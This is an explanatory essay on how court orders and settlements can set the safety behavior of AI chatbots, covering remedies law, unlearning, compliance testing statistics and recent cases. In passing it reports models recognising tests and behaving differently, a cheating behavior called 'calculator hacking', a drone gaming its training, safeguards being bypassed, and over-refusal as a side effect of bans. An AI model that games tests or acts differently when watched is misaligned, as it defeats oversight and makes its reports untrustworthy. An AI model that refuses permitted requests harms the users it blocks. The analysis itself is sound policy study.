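# Court Orders and Settlements as Ways of Specifying AI Safety Behavior

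## What can a court order a company to do, and how does a settlement become binding?

When someone sues an artificial intelligence (AI) company in the United States, the case can end in a payment, in rules for how the company must run its product (called conduct terms), or in both. Conduct terms might forbid a chatbot to hold sexual conversations with children, or require the company to test each new model before release and show an outside auditor the results. Judges write some conduct terms after a trial, and companies agree to others in settlements. Either way, the terms from one lawsuit can change how a model answers everyone who uses it. People disagree about whether this is a sensible way to set the safety behavior of AI models. Critics worry that judges lack the necessary technical knowledge, and that companies under threat of damages will make their models refuse too much.

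Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, and several state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) have opened investigations or filed their own cases. In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 earlier court remedies and settlements, from tobacco to data privacy, to work out what remedies to seek in these cases. They concluded that money alone is unlikely to prevent future harm, because large companies can absorb the payments. Four of the eight authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs in chatbot suits, so this is partly an advocate's view.

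### The forms an outcome can take

| Form | Who can obtain it | Does the public see the terms? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Anyone who proves that the company caused a loss the law recognizes | Yes | The winner can collect from the company's assets |
| Injunction | A private or public plaintiff who persuades a judge | Yes, apart from any sealed passages | Penalties for contempt of court |
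| Consent decree | Parties who agree on terms and get a judge's approval | Yes, as a rule | Penalties for contempt of court |
| Assurance to a state attorney general | The attorney general, usually without a trial | Usually | A lawsuit, often with the breach as evidence |
| Federal Trade Commission order | The Commission, by consent or after its own hearing | Yes | A civil penalty for each violation |
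| Abatement order | Usually a state or local government | Yes | Penalties for contempt of court |
| Private settlement | The parties alone | Often not | A new lawsuit for breach of contract |

A court can order a company to pay damages, which compensate for a loss but leave the company free to carry on as before, at the risk of paying again. A court can also issue an injunction, which orders the company to do something or to stop doing something. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which applies during the lawsuit, or a permanent one at its end. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can, for example, fine it for each day until it complies.

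Most civil cases settle before a court rules on them. The reference article *Consent Decree* describes the usual process, in which the two sides sign a private agreement and the court dismisses the case at the plaintiff's request. If the company later breaks the agreement, the plaintiff has to start a new case. A consent decree avoids this because the judge enters the agreed terms as the court's own order. The Department of Justice's *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023) explains that a settlement agreement is enforced through a lawsuit for breach of contract, while a consent decree is enforced through a motion for contempt. That guidance concerns states and cities as defendants, but the same distinction applies to companies.

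Private parties can agree to keep their terms confidential, so a family's settlement with a chatbot company may change the product without outsiders learning how. Federal lawyers have much less freedom to keep terms secret, because under the Department of Justice's *General Civil Settlement Principles* (2018), they do not sign final settlements or consent decrees with confidentiality provisions.

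Some decrees also appoint a monitor, an outside person or firm that checks compliance. The Department of Justice treats monitors as neutral officers of the court. For decrees on police departments, it recommends capping monitors' yearly fees, appointing them for terms of two or three years, and holding a hearing within five years on whether the decree should end.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national agency for consumer protection and competition, can start a case without going to court. It may issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law (FTC, 2025). The company can fight the charges before an administrative judge or sign a consent agreement without admitting liability. If it signs, the Commission normally takes public comment for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. If the company breaks a final order, a federal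 court sets a civil penalty for each violation and can add an injunction. The underlying statute bans "unfair or deceptive" practices only in general terms, and a first violation ordinarily carries no fine. The order turns this general ban into specific duties, with a penalty for each breach. The Commission can also skip its own procedure and ask a federal court directly for an injunction.

Many state consumer-protection laws let the state attorney general accept a written promise from a company instead of suing, under names such as "assurance of voluntary compliance" or "assurance of discontinuance". Nobody has to prove that the company did wrong. If the company breaks the promise, the attorney general still has to go to court. In New York and Texas, for instance, the breach then counts as prima facie evidence that the company violated the underlying law, which is sufficient unless the company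 rebuts it.

Abatement is a remedy for a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. A government that proves a public nuisance can ask the judge to order the defendant to end it and repair the harm it is still causing, by changing its conduct, paying money, or both. Governments have brought public nuisance claims against social media companies. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million, and a judge decided separately what it had to change.

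### Rules that shape the wording

Winning at trial does not entitle a plaintiff to an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that the auction site eBay infringed a patent on a kind of electronic market. The trial judge refused an injunction, largely because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and did not use them commercially itself. The appeals court reversed, under a general rule that proven infringement leads to an injunction. The Supreme Court rejected both shortcuts and sent the case back. A plaintiff, it held, must show:

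1. that it has suffered an irreparable injury;
2. that money and other remedies at law cannot adequately compensate for that injury;
3. that the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order;
4. that a permanent injunction would not harm the public interest.

Even then, the trial judge has discretion. In a chatbot case, a plaintiff should be able to argue easily that money cannot compensate for a child's death. Showing that an order serves the public interest is harder, because a restriction that protects some users may deny useful answers to others. Private plaintiffs in federal court must also show a real threat of future injury to themselves, which is difficult for someone who has stopped using the product. State courts apply their own versions of these tests, and some require less of a state that is enforcing its own consumer-protection statute.

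Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices in *eBay*, warned that when a patent covers one small component of a product, the patent holder can use the threat of an injunction against the whole product to extract far more than the component is worth. Fear of an order against its whole service could similarly give a chatbot company a reason to offer changes to one feature first.

An injunction also has to tell the company exactly what to do, because the company can be punished for disobeying it. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in the title *Provisional and Final Remedies*, requires the judge to give reasons, state the terms specifically, and describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or another document. Some state rules are nearly identical, such as Texas's *Rule 683. Form and Scope of Injunction or Restraining Order*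 (1984).

Appeals courts enforce the requirement that orders be specific. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that an order telling a university to "preserve" its women's sports teams during a lawsuit was not specific enough. In a software dispute, the Federal Circuit (2022) threw out one paragraph of an injunction because it did not make clear whether, or to what extent, the defendant could keep using its Harmony platform. An order to "operate a safe chatbot" would almost certainly fail for the same reason. An order to follow the company's published safety policy would probably fail too, unless the judge copied the relevant parts into the order.

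Rule 65(d) also makes an injunction binding only on the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. An injunction against a model's developer does not by itself bind an independent firm that has downloaded the model and built its own chatbot on it.

A settlement entered as a consent decree can give broader relief than a court could award after a trial, because its obligations come from the parties' agreement. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), also cited as *Local No. 93 v. Cleveland*. The city had settled a discrimination suit by agreeing to a decree that reserved some fire-department promotions for minority candidates. A firefighters' union objected that the civil rights statute barred a judge from ordering benefits for people who were not victims of discrimination. The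 Court held that even if the statute limited what a judge could impose after trial, it did not limit what an employer could agree to.

The decree must still resolve a dispute that the court has power to hear, fall within the general scope of the case as the parties pleaded it, and further the aims of the law on which the complaint is based. The parties cannot agree to break that law or impose duties on someone who has not consented. A third party who has joined the case can object at a hearing but cannot veto the settlement.

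Justice White dissented, writing that the statute existed to protect job applicants and employees, not "to protect employers against themselves". He argued that a candidate who lost a promotion suffered the same harm whether the city had acted voluntarily or under a judge's order. His objection also applies to AI. A company and a state can agree on restrictions that no judge would have imposed, as Meta did in its 2026 settlement with a group of states, and the users who live with those restrictions take no part in the negotiation.

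In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court considered when a court may change a decree because the facts have changed since the parties agreed to it. The decree, from 1979, called for a new jail in Boston with a single cell for each person awaiting trial. Planners had expected the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226, but it rose. In 1989, with the jail still under construction, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The trial judge refused, relying on an older test that required a "grievous wrong" before a court would alter a decree.

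The Supreme Court replaced that test with a more flexible one for decrees that reform public institutions. A party seeking to modify a decree must show a significant change in facts or law, and its proposed modification must be suitably tailored to that change. New facts can suffice if they make compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcement would harm the public interest. Inconvenience is not enough, and a party that anticipated the change when it signed faces a heavy burden. If federal law later forbids something the decree requires, the court must modify the decree.

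It was unclear at first how far the flexible test helps a private company. *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) reported that lower courts disagreed about applying it outside institutional reform, though some appeals courts have applied it to business decrees. An AI developer would also struggle to argue that a new model was unforeseen. The industry expects new models within months, even when a company has promised to run one particular filter. The Supreme Court observed in a footnote that parties can avoid returning to court over insignificant changes by not writing an overly detailed decree. But Rule 65(d) requires an injunction's terms to be specific, so whoever drafts conduct terms for a chatbot has to find wording that is definite enough to enforce but general enough to still apply when the model is replaced.

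### The First Amendment and Section 230

The First Amendment to the US Constitution is one of two federal protections that limit what plaintiffs can win. It stops the government from restricting speech, or forcing people to speak, except in narrow circumstances. A court order is government action, so an injunction about what a chatbot may write can raise a First Amendment issue. Courts have not settled whether, or when, a chatbot's output counts as protected speech.

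Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects their good-faith removal of objectionable material. This is why a social network is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. A chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to this protection because its own system composes the reply, but few courts have ruled on this.

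For years social media companies used both defenses to end cases early. Chapman and colleagues report that courts increasingly let such claims proceed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the first suit against a chatbot company, Character.AI, to go forward, and the parties settled before trial.

### Where a chatbot's behavior is set

A chatbot is a product built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies by predicting what comes next. Its developer can influence those replies at several points, which differ greatly in cost and reliability.

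If developers leave detailed instructions for making weapons out of the training data, the model will have less information about them, but changing the data for an existing model can require an expensive new training run. Fine-tuning is further training, on a smaller scale, with examples or ratings of good and bad replies. This stage shapes much of how a model responds, including when it refuses. It makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but it does not install a rule that the model must follow.

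The system prompt contains written instructions that the company places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. Staff can rewrite it in minutes. The model mostly follows it, though a long conversation or a determined user can weaken its effect. Classifiers are models that sort inputs, outputs or users into categories, such as harmful or harmless, adult or minor. A company can use one to block a message before it reaches the chatbot, or a reply before it reaches the user.

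The rest of the product includes age checks, default settings, time limits, parental controls, what the chatbot remembers from earlier sessions, and whether a person reviews alarming conversations. Much of this is ordinary software. For example, a daily time limit works the same way on every account, whatever the model writes.

Safeguards can mistakenly stop harmless requests from being answered or let harmful ones through. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A good answer warns against combining bleach and ammonia, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. If the model declines to answer, its refusal is an over-refusal, because it could have answered safely and usefully. Vague advice to "be careful with chemicals" would also be an over-refusal, because the term includes empty deflection. If a classifier blocks the question as a request for poison, the block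 is a false alarm. If another user asks for the quantities needed to gas a neighbor, and the safeguard lets the request through and the chatbot answers it, the error is a miss.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people ask about cleaning products and ten of them mean harm. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will block about 100 harmless questions, so roughly eleven of every twelve questions it blocks are harmless. Engineers can make the classifier stricter and perhaps catch the tenth dangerous request, but it will usually block more harmless ones too.

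## How do the words of an order become the behavior of a model?

A court order changes a chatbot only when someone at the company changes the training data, the model, the system prompt, a classifier or the ordinary software around them. Conduct terms fall into five kinds, and each requires work on a different part of the system. The table gives invented examples of wording for a company that runs a companion chatbot.

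| Kind of term | Invented wording | What an engineer would change |
|---|---|---|
| Output ban | "The chatbot shall not engage in sexual role-play with a user under 18." | Fine-tuning, the system prompt, and classifiers for messages, replies and users' ages |
| Required feature or default | "Memory of past sessions shall be off by default on minors' accounts." | Ordinary product software |
| Performance threshold | "The age classifier shall mistake no more than 5% of minors for adults." | Whatever the company chooses, usually the classifier or its cutoff |
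| Process duty | "Before releasing a new model, the company shall test it for self-harm content and give an auditor the results." | The release procedure, and the product only if the company acts on the results |
| Deletion | "The company shall delete chats it collected from children under 13, and any model it trained on them." | Stored data, then the model, which the company must retrain or withdraw |

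A ban on certain outputs is hard to carry out because fine-tuning, the system prompt and classifiers make forbidden replies rarer but, even together, do not eliminate them. The company can therefore prove only that violations are rare, while an order worded "shall not" allows none. With millions of users, someone will eventually get a forbidden reply, and a judge then has to decide whether one violation is contempt. Some federal courts excuse a few violations if the company took every reasonable step. A ban can also make a model refuse too much, as when a chatbot barred from sexual role-play with teenagers stops answering their questions about contraception.

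Required features and defaults are much easier to check, since an auditor can open a test account and look for them. They fail when users switch them off, or when they depend on a judgment that software makes badly. For example, a crisis-line notice that must appear whenever a user expresses suicidal intent works only as well as the classifier that detects that intent.

Sometimes a company cannot make the distinction that an order requires. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). It restored access in stages, after training a classifier to block the method the government had cited for bypassing its safeguards. The government's order was an export-control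 directive, not a court order, but an injunction protecting "minors" poses the same problem for a service that does not know its users' ages.

A performance threshold lets the company choose the method, so the threshold can still apply after the company replaces the model. Meta accepted such error limits for its age checks in its 2026 settlement. The evidence of compliance is the error rate on a test group of people with verified ages. The threshold fails if the test group is easier to classify than the real users, or if it limits one kind of error but lets the other increase.

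Process duties produce records, so compliance is easy to document. But a company can complete every step and still release the model it would have released anyway. Auditors may also need material that the company regards as a trade secret. For disputes over government agencies' use of AI, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes submitting such material confidentially to the court and, where appropriate, to the challengers' experts. The same arrangement would suit a chatbot case.

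The FTC has ordered companies to delete models as well as data, and deletion orders leave outsiders the least to examine. The company can produce logs and sworn statements, but a court can hardly confirm that no copy survives. Even complete deletion may not change the chatbot's behavior much.

### Orders addressed to code

*Remedies for Robots*, by the Stanford legal scholars Lemley and Casey (2019), was the first full treatment of injunctions against learning systems. Its "robots" include self-driving cars and software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. The paper starts from an apparent advantage of these injunctions over those against people and companies, who often resist them. Once a programmer has translated an order into code, the machine will follow it, which gives the judge a "virtual guarantee of compliance".

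People read unstated exceptions into rules, but machines do not. A driver knows that she may cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a child. A judge who has forbidden a landowner to cut timber will not punish him for cutting down a rotten tree about to fall on the neighbor's house. A programmer has to foresee such exceptions and write them down. Lemley and Casey open with a drone that engineers were training to fly toward the center of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back in, so it learned to leave the circle on purpose.

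A flat prohibition also doesn't limit what the company should sacrifice to avoid the forbidden result. Self-driving cars under an absolute order not to hit pedestrians might avoid city streets and crowd onto the freeways, because the injunction in effect makes hitting someone infinitely bad. Similarly, the surest way to keep a chatbot from ever encouraging self-harm is to make it refuse to discuss sadness.

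Other orders may be impossible to obey. The owner of a robot often lacks the skill, or even the right, to change its code. The developer has both, but may not be able to make a system unlearn a pattern it found in data. If a judge forbids a parole algorithm from considering race, it may rely instead on the street where a prisoner grew up. Removing a variable can also create a new injustice. Software that ignores gender overstates the risk that women will reoffend, because it groups them with men, who reoffend more often.

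Lemley and Casey noted that courts traditionally prefer forbidding conduct to commanding it. They said this preference makes little sense for AI, since both kinds of order require the company to redesign its product. They suggested that judges order a result, let the company find the method, and allow it time to test the new code. Since an order must be specific, a judge might tell a carmaker to make its cars stop when the chance that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection exceeds 0.2%.

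That number is precise, but the car's own software produces the estimate. A car that underestimated the danger could comply with the order and still hit people, so the judge would also have to specify how to check the estimates. Lemley and Casey would reserve shutdown, which they call the "robot death penalty", for systems that do more harm than good and that no milder order can fix.

Language models have partly changed this since 2019. A chatbot takes instructions in English and infers many of the exceptions. If its system prompt forbids it to discuss methods of suicide, it will usually still offer a crisis number. It is much less literal than the robot Lemley and Casey had in mind, but its obedience isn't guaranteed, because it follows the prompt only most of the time. A classifier with a fixed cutoff is still quite close to that robot.

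### Removing what a model has learned

Lemley and Casey thought courts would have an easier time if they could control a system's training data, but doubted that this would guarantee good behavior. Five years later, Lemley was one of many computer scientists and lawyers who examined the question more closely in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). The paper separates two goals that people often call "unlearning" without distinguishing them. Removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data on a model. Suppression means making the model, or the product around it, less likely to deliver certain outputs.

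A company can delete a record from a database, but what a model has learned is spread across billions of numbers, called parameters, and nobody can find and erase the ones that reflect a given document. The surest way to remove the document's influence is to train a new model without it, which can be prohibitively expensive.

Even then, the company has not controlled the model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's own photographs of him. Similarly, a company could retrain its chatbot without the chats it had wrongly collected from teenagers, and the new model could still flirt with teenagers.

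Suppression acts directly on outputs, but it is imperfect, and the product usually has to keep some of the unwanted information. For example, a filter cannot block pictures of Spiderman unless it can recognize him. Bogen and colleagues concluded that judges should expect imperfect results from a company's best efforts.

Engineers can alter an existing model with less effort, but the changes tend to be shallow. In an experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model made to "unlearn" knowledge after training regained it within 50 steps of further training, while a model trained on filtered data took 350 steps to learn it. According to *RepSelect* (Sondej, 2026), a few examples in the prompt, which an ordinary user could type, can also bring back the unwanted behavior.

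Methods for removing unwanted behavior from a model are improving. Sondej's technique reduced the probability of the targeted answers, and the reduction that remained after deliberate attempts to retrain the behavior was 4 to 40 times larger than with five widely used methods. The technique worked on abusive and flattering tendencies as well as on dangerous knowledge, so it may eventually help with orders about a chatbot's manner.

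A judge in a defamation case might want something narrower, such as correcting one false statement about one person. Model editing is meant to do this by changing the parameters behind a single fact. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested leading methods in realistic conditions and found that they had limited practical effect. Earlier studies found that edits can also damage a model's unrelated abilities. For now, ordering a company to "edit the model" would be an unreliable way to get the statement corrected.

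The choice of method also determines what counts as proof of compliance. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026), a survey, argues that deleting a record, suppressing a reply and editing a fact are different outcomes, and that a test of one does not establish another. A chatbot product may also hold the same information in saved memories, search indexes and caches, and the information can reappear from there after the company has removed it from the model. A plaintiff who objects to the company's use of children's chats should therefore ask for deletion in all of these places, and for retraining. A plaintiff who objects to what the chatbot tells children needs limits on outputs and a way to test them, and deletion is mostly irrelevant.

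### When only misses count

In an invented example, users hold 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 1,000 of these would violate an output ban if unfiltered. The company installs a classifier that catches 99% of the violating conversations and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It misses 10 violations and blocks 9,990 permitted conversations.

The plaintiffs find the ten misses and ask the judge to hold the company in contempt. Nobody goes to court over the false alarms, since each of those users lost only one conversation. So the engineers lower the classifier's cutoff, which makes it block conversations on weaker evidence. Suppose it now catches 99.9% of violations but blocks 5% of harmless conversations.

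| Setting | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original cutoff | 10 | 9,990 |
| Tighter cutoff | 1 | 49,950 |

The company has avoided nine misses but caused 39,960 more false alarms, or 4,440 for each miss avoided. The change saves the company money if a miss costs it more than 4,440 times as much as a false alarm. If each false alarm costs it one cent in lost business, for example, the penalty per miss must be above $44.40. This calculation leaves out the losses to the blocked users, some of whom may have been asking for help with the danger that the ban addresses.

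Whether 4,440 blocked conversations are too many depends on what the order bans. Blocking that many is justified if it stops one set of usable instructions for a biological weapon, but not if it stops only a swear word. If an order penalizes a company only for failing to block banned content, the company decides how many blocked conversations are acceptable, and its interests differ from the public's.

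A judge could instead limit both kinds of error, for example to 10 misses per million conversations and false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones. The original classifier would pass, but the tighter one would exceed the false-alarm limit. To get below 10 misses, the company would have to build a better classifier rather than just move the cutoff. Someone would also have to review samples of both blocked and unblocked conversations, and the parties would have to agree on what counts as harmless.

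### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose an auditor runs *n* test conversations and finds no violations. If *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a violation is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula, which it credits to Hanley, to surgeons whose patients had not yet had a given complication. So 3,000 tests without a violation support the claim that violations occur in fewer than 0.1% of conversations.

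The formula comes from the probability that all *n* tests come out clean. If each test independently has a probability *p* of showing a violation, that probability is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest violation rate that is still plausible after *n* clean tests. For small *p*, the solution is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. For example, a chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.1% would pass 3,000 tests in a row only about 5% of the time.

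In the invented example, the violation rate is 0.1% before the company installs any classifier, so a clean run of 3,000 ordinary conversations is only modest evidence that the classifier has any effect. With the original cutoff, the classifier lets through ten violations per million conversations, a rate of 0.001%. An auditor would need 300,000 clean tests to support a claim that the rate is no higher, but a chatbot with exactly that rate would produce three violations, on average, in that many tests. The auditor would therefore need a larger sample and a rule that tolerates a few failures.

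Researchers have looked for ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), whose title refers to 99.999% accuracy, uses a method that learns where a model's rare failures cluster on benchmark problems, tests those areas more heavily, and corrects the estimated failure rate for the extra testing there. An auditor can also test only with requests that violate the ban. Three hundred such tests without a miss support a miss rate below 1%, provided that the requests resemble those that users actually write.

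The words of an order often do not become the behavior of a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that developers usually pick test prompts because they are difficult or extreme, and that models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. The researchers instead took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts.

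The forecasts of actual rates were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. For that model, the method was also no better overall than assuming its predecessor's rates would continue. If an order set a limit of 0.1%, a company that had honestly forecast 0.05% could easily exceed it.

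The auditor must also fix the number of tests in advance. Otherwise, a company whose true violation rate is 0.1% could run batches of 3,000 tests until one came out clean, with about an even chance of succeeding within 14 batches. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound that remains valid however often the tester looks at the results and whenever the tester stops. The bound applies to a different quantity, the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. An auditor who checks only for listed violations learns nothing about that chance.

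Long conversations weaken the inference further. If a chatbot breaks a ban in 0.1% of its replies, and each reply is independent, about 18% of conversations with 200 replies will contain a violation. But replies are not independent, because one violation in a conversation may make another more likely, so 3,000 replies from thirty conversations provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate tests. The order therefore has to specify whether violations are counted by reply or by conversation. Williams and colleagues regenerated a single reply in each conversation, and they acknowledge that this may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other. Their early trials with several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but they studied general ChatGPT traffic, which may differ from months of intimate conversation with a companion chatbot.

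Finally, the 3/*n* rule applies only to the system that the auditor tested, and companies keep changing their systems. A new model, a rewritten system prompt or a different classifier cutoff can each alter the violation rate. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more while a single model was in service than when a new one replaced it, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this. Strictly, the auditor has to restart the count of clean tests after every change, so a company that revised its system prompt weekly would need 3,000 new tests a week to keep supporting its 0.1% claim. An order can reduce this burden by requiring full tests only for major releases and checks on samples of live conversations in between, but those checks find a violation only after a user has encountered it.

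## What have courts and settlements already required of AI systems?

Only a few courts and agencies have told an AI company how its system must behave. Most of their orders protect copyright or punish misleading advertising, and a minority concern safety. The table also includes promises that OpenAI made to two states, neither of which had sued it.

| Case or agreement | Main concern | What the company must do | Who checks |
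|---|---|---|---|
| Concord v. Anthropic, California, 2025 | Copyright | Keep its filters against song lyrics | The music publishers |
| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich, 2025 | Copyright | Stop reproducing and storing certain lyrics | GEMA |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg, 2025 | A false statement | Stop making one claim about Campact | Campact |
| Offlimits v. xAI, Amsterdam, 2026 | Safety | Stop making undressing images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Offlimits |
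| Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Deception | Explain its accuracy figures | The Texas attorney general |
| FTC and Everalbum, 2021 | Deception | Delete photos and the models trained on them | The FTC |
| FTC and Rite Aid, 2023 | Safety | Stop using face recognition for five years | The FTC |
| FTC and Rytr, 2024 | Deception | Stop selling a review generator (withdrawn in 2025) | The FTC |
| OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware, 2025 | Safety | Let a committee halt unsafe releases | The two attorneys general |

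A New Mexico judgment against Meta, which is mostly about social media, also has a clause on chatbots.

### Song lyrics and a false statement

In 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic for copyright infringement, partly because its chatbot, Claude, would write out the lyrics of their songs. They asked for a preliminary injunction, mainly to stop Anthropic from training future models on their lyrics and to make it keep the filters, or "guardrails", it had already installed. Anthropic agreed to keep the filters, and a judge entered the agreement as an order on January 2, 2025.

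*Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) requires Anthropic to maintain its guardrails on current models and apply them consistently to new ones. Anthropic may change how the guardrails work as long as the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". During the lawsuit, the publishers can notify Anthropic that lyrics are getting through. Anthropic must then investigate and reply in writing, saying when and how it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it won't. The publishers can go back to the judge at any time, and the judge can enforce the agreement.

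Like a performance threshold, this wording can still apply when one model replaces another. But the order does not specify what the guardrails are or how often they fail. To prove that Anthropic had weakened them, the publishers would need to know how well the guardrails worked in January 2025. The parties could have measured this by running a fixed set of prompts at the time and keeping the results.

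The publishers are also the only outsiders with a role in checking compliance, and they have no reason to report requests that Claude wrongly refuses. If Claude refuses to quote one line of a song for a review, or to help a songwriter revise her own verse, nobody has a right to complain under the order. The parties exchange their notices privately, so the public cannot tell how often Claude has produced lyrics it should have withheld. The rest of the dispute continued, and according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the judge let the publishers pursue a claim that Anthropic profits from its users' infringement.

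A court in Munich went further and treated the model itself as an infringing copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known authors. Simple requests made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word. The judges held that a model that has memorized a text contains a reproduction of it, even before anyone asks for it (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). German law has an exception for text and data mining, but the court held that it covers only preparing the training data, not the training itself.

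The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court also upheld GEMA's claims for damages and information, but rejected a claim that ChatGPT had harmed the lyricists' reputations by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

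The two bans require different engineering. OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from reciting the lyrics with an output filter. To obey the ban on storage, it would have to either remove the lyrics from the model or run the model on servers outside Germany. Removing them may mean retraining the model, while moving the servers would be much cheaper and would leave the model unchanged. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

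The narrowest order so far concerns one false claim by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had said that the German campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a temporary injunction, and heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must ensure that Grok no longer makes this claim.

A filter can easily block the exact sentence, but Grok can express the same claim in many other ways, so xAI needs a classifier that recognizes the meaning. The classifier must also let Grok discuss the lawsuit or explain that the claim is false. German law allows a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of such an order, but only if the company was at fault, so the court can excuse an error that reasonable precautions would not have prevented.

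### Sexualized images from Grok

In late December 2025, Musk announced that users of X, his social network, could have Grok edit images posted there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images over the next eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On about January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation to paying users, and it added technical restrictions later that month. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, thought these measures were inadequate and asked an Amsterdam judge for an urgent injunction.

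According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), lawyers for xAI and X wrote on March 6 that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without their consent. Three days later, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man, and Grok produced a video of him undressing without checking whether he had agreed.

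The companies answered that they had tried the same prompts and that the version of Grok inside X refused them. The judge was not persuaded. The companies had also argued that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance, which contradicted their claim that such images were impossible to generate. They admitted that they had not tested prompts mentioning a child's age, because the law forbids such tests. This is an obstacle for any auditor of such a ban, since the most direct test of the safeguard may be a crime.

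xAI's other defense was that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge held that this did not matter for an injunction. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. For images of real people, he relied on European data protection law. Invented children have no personal data, so for child sexual abuse material he relied on the general Dutch law of wrongful acts.

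On March 26, 2026, the judge:

- forbade xAI to generate or distribute sexual images in which Grok wholly or partly undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent;
- forbade xAI to produce, distribute or possess material in the Netherlands that counts as child pornography under Dutch law, where Grok generates it;
- forbade the companies that run X to offer Grok there while it violates these bans, though for X's American company only the ban on undressing images counts;
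- ordered each company to confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied, and how.

Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which it disobeys the order, up to €10 million. The judge did not choose a technical method, set an error rate or appoint an auditor. He reasoned that if the companies had made such images impossible, as they said, they would never have to pay.

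That takes the companies at their word, but it is hard to reconcile with how the technology works. Because the penalty is charged per day, one forbidden image costs as much as 10,000 on the same day. A company whose safeguard failed once a day would reach the cap after 100 days, after which further failures would cost it nothing under this judgment. A penalty that rose with the number of images, or with the failure rate in an agreed test, would have given xAI more reason to keep reducing failures.

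The ban is probably still right. Grok cannot determine whether the person in a photograph has consented, so the obvious way to comply is to refuse to undress any real person. Some legitimate users would lose out, such as a model who wants a swimwear picture of herself, but their loss is small compared with the harm to people whose images strangers undress.

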